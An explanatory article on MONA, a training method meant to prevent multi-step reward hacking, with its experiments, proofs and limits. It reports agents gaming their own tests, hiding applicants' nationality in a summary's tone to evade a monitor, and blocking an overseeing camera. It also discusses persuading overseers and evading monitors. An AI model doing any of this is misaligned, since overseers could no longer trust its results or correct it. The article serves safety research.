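Most credit assignment methods pass credit backwards, so an early step gains credit when a later one is rewarded. An agent can therefore learn to prepare an exploit long before it collects the reward. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose crediting each step only with its immediate reward and with how useful an overseer, either a person or a trusted model, expects the step to be. Later results do not change that credit, so the training is short-sighted and only the overseer looks ahead.

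### One exploit under two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA credits it with

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Once the approval is part of the reward, MONA amounts to ordinary training with γ set to 0.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge gives 0.1 for correct tests without checking whether they cover the difficult cases, and the program earns the share of the tests it passes. The agent's programs pass 60 per cent of thorough tests and all trivial ones. Ignoring discounting, the credits are:

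| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary credit for writing the tests | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| MONA credit for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training makes trivial tests more likely, although the judge never preferred them. MONA gives trivial and thorough tests the same credit, so it doesn't push the agent towards trivial ones even if the judge can't tell that they are bad. It would push the agent towards thorough tests only if the overseer approved of thoroughness, and towards trivial tests if the overseer mistakenly preferred them.

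Farquhar and colleagues call an exploit multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. Under MONA, the pacing agent in the corridor would also have left. From the cell beside the exit, stepping out earns 1.5 immediately, including the bonus, while stepping back earns nothing. The bonus it could collect by stepping forward again doesn't count because γ is 0.

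The overseer's approval replaces a critic's value estimate for the next state, and later results don't update it. A successful exploit therefore doesn't raise the value assigned to the states that led to it, but any error in the overseer's judgement stays in the reward until somebody notices it.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two objectives in three environments. Within each environment, the two kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

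The coding experiment followed the pattern of the example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a program. A fixed copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, and the tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

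After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically repeated one trivial test ten times and wrote programs that passed it without solving the problem. They earned high measured reward but did badly on good-quality hidden tests. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. Both groups tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. A penalty of 0.002 per character of the program probably strengthened the effect, since trivial programs are short.

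In the loan experiment, the same model summarized a synthetic loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalized any hint of it in the summary. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent without access to nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

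MONA agents scored close to that limit in five runs, and ordinary agents scored nearly 1. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both groups, on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores did not. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

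The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, and that this influenced which exploit it found.

The remaining environment is a 4-by-4 grid where an agent is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, for up to 50 steps. An agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and earn at least 1.5, while an agent that pushes in one box can earn at most 1.

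The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the results show what MONA can do with an excellent overseer. Agents that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents that looked much further ahead learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead without learning to block it.

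Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their released data:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that started out always using the exploit. The agent unlearned it in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the intended behaviour. MONA can therefore work even after an agent has discovered the exploit, at least when the overseer's approval is this good.

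All three environments made exploitation unusually easy to produce and observe, and the language-model tasks lasted only two steps. The researchers also built a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude. The agents sometimes tried colluding but didn't settle on it, so MONA had no exploit to prevent.

### The limits of an overseer's foresight

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have given the move low approval, so MONA would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback, arguing that once agents far exceed human ability, people may be unable to tell a brilliant plan they don't understand from a harmful one that scores well.

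The overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. Suppose an expert usually takes a step that leads to success 60 per cent of the time, while another step would raise the chance to 80 per cent even if the same expert carried on from there. An overseer who predicts this correctly will approve of the better step, and training with MONA will teach the agent to take it, whereas an agent that copied the expert would stay at 60 per cent.

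Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version. If the approval for each step equals the return the expert would get after it, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state. If the approval instead equals the return under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. Both results assume accurate predictions. They concern the measured reward, so they offer no protection where that reward is wrong.

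In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah answered a reader who asked whether the overseer could simply choose the actions itself. They replied that true performance rose during training in both language-model experiments, so the agents had improved on the model they started from. They conceded that the coding result is weaker evidence, because the researchers told the agent to program badly but gave the judge no such instruction. In the loan task, the agent and the monitor used the same model, but much of the agent's improvement probably came from rewards for matching the data rather than from the monitor's foresight.

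### Exploits within a single step

MONA has no effect on exploits that earn reward immediately. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs removed the advantage of doing this, but MONA did nothing to discourage it. MONA also would not have helped with the policy that answered every mathematics problem with one opening sentence, because that sentence earned full marks immediately.

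Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single action is easier to judge than a long plan and gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with the judging. A single action can also do less damage, provided developers keep the steps small. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This may severely restrict a very capable agent, which could do great harm with one message or command.

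An agent can also try to win approval for a step that only looks useful. One reader imagined an agent that operates a computer while other models debate the merit of each action, and asked whether it would learn to please the judges instead of doing the task. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that he expected such an agent to be inefficient but not useless, and gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then see from the history that the agent was on the wrong page and approve going back.

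That answer deals with honest mistakes by an overseer of a fairly weak agent. It is less reassuring if the agent can persuade the overseer, because the overseer would have to recognize a mistake before correcting it. Another commenter suggested having AI debaters point out flaws in each proposed step to a human rater, who would mark down steps that are hard to understand. This would make persuasion harder, but only if the human and the debaters together are difficult to fool.

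Small steps that each earn approval can also add up to an exploit by accident. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that looking less far ahead is always safer, or even that looking further ahead always earns more. In a small example they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

A trained agent may also reason about the future in ways its training didn't reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a choice between two buttons. The first ends the episode and gives the agent a reward of 1. The second subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. If every agent presses the second button, each ends up with 9, so an agent that expects its successors to reason as it does might press it for selfish reasons. MONA's updates would discourage the second button during training, because pressing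 it lowers the current reward. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training might still produce an agent that chooses a step to commit its later selves to some goal.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer could make better predictions by checking what happens after a step. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen model and using the reward for that model's decision as approval for the summary. The agent no longer gained by coordinating with its own later step, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen model. It conveyed nationality through the summary's tone, which changed the frozen model's decisions.

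Rollout labels such as Math-Shepherd's credit a step in much the same way, so MONA rules them out as a source of approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of forming approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
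| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The agent can win approval for a step that only looks useful |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward from an exploit without revealing the exploit |
| Finishes the task itself and checks the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any exploit that works in the simulation |
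| Has the agent finish the task for real | The result is ordinary training |

They expect that it will often be right to base approval on a prediction of how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, and they used this kind of approval in the main experiments. For computer use, Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. This helps with simple mistakes and only slightly relaxes the ban on results, although a larger step would give the agent more influence over what the overseer sees.

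Heath used the camera task to test approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the exploit, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Its average true return was −0.363, not much better than the −0.5 it would get by wandering for all 50 steps.

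The run lasted 1,536 training steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything can't exploit the reward. Longer training might have made the agent competent, or taught it to exploit errors in the classifiers. The pilot therefore can't settle whether learned approval is safe, but it does show that the near-perfect result with ideal approval doesn't automatically carry over to an overseer that has to learn.

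### The earlier case for supervising process

MONA draws on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that take the actions an overseer would approve of. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by the AI research organization Ought, argued more broadly for judging systems by how they work instead of what they achieve. Judging the process makes machine learning usable where results are unavailable, as in long-range forecasting or policy decisions. In the longer term, it is meant to prevent disasters caused by systems that game measures of their results.

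Ought (2022) gives the example of an adviser on business decisions. Developers could train it on the returns its decisions later produce, so that it learns what looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that a supervisor, with help from AI tools, judges to be good beforehand. A compromise would rely on human choices made in advance and use an opaque predictor to choose between options that look about equally good.

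Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback experimentally in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Feedback on final answers was enough to make those answers accurate, and it needed fewer labels. Reducing errors in the reasoning required feedback on the steps or a model that approximated it. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

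Judging steps doesn't by itself stop credit from passing backwards. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan experiments were judged separately on their first step, and they still learned to exploit the reward. A reader of the blog post asked whether MONA just meant using process feedback. Shah replied that it also means not propagating rewards backwards, and that the main experiments had tested this part.

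In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring first and did not yet recommend MONA, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking in the systems of the time. But they warned against training an agent on a monitor's verdicts with ordinary reinforcement learning, which can teach the agent to evade the monitor. The core team has since moved to other work, and hoped that others would test MONA on tasks not chosen for being exploitable. The calculator hacking that OpenAI later found in GPT-5.1 would be a hard case for MONA, because a model can make a superficial search in a single step.
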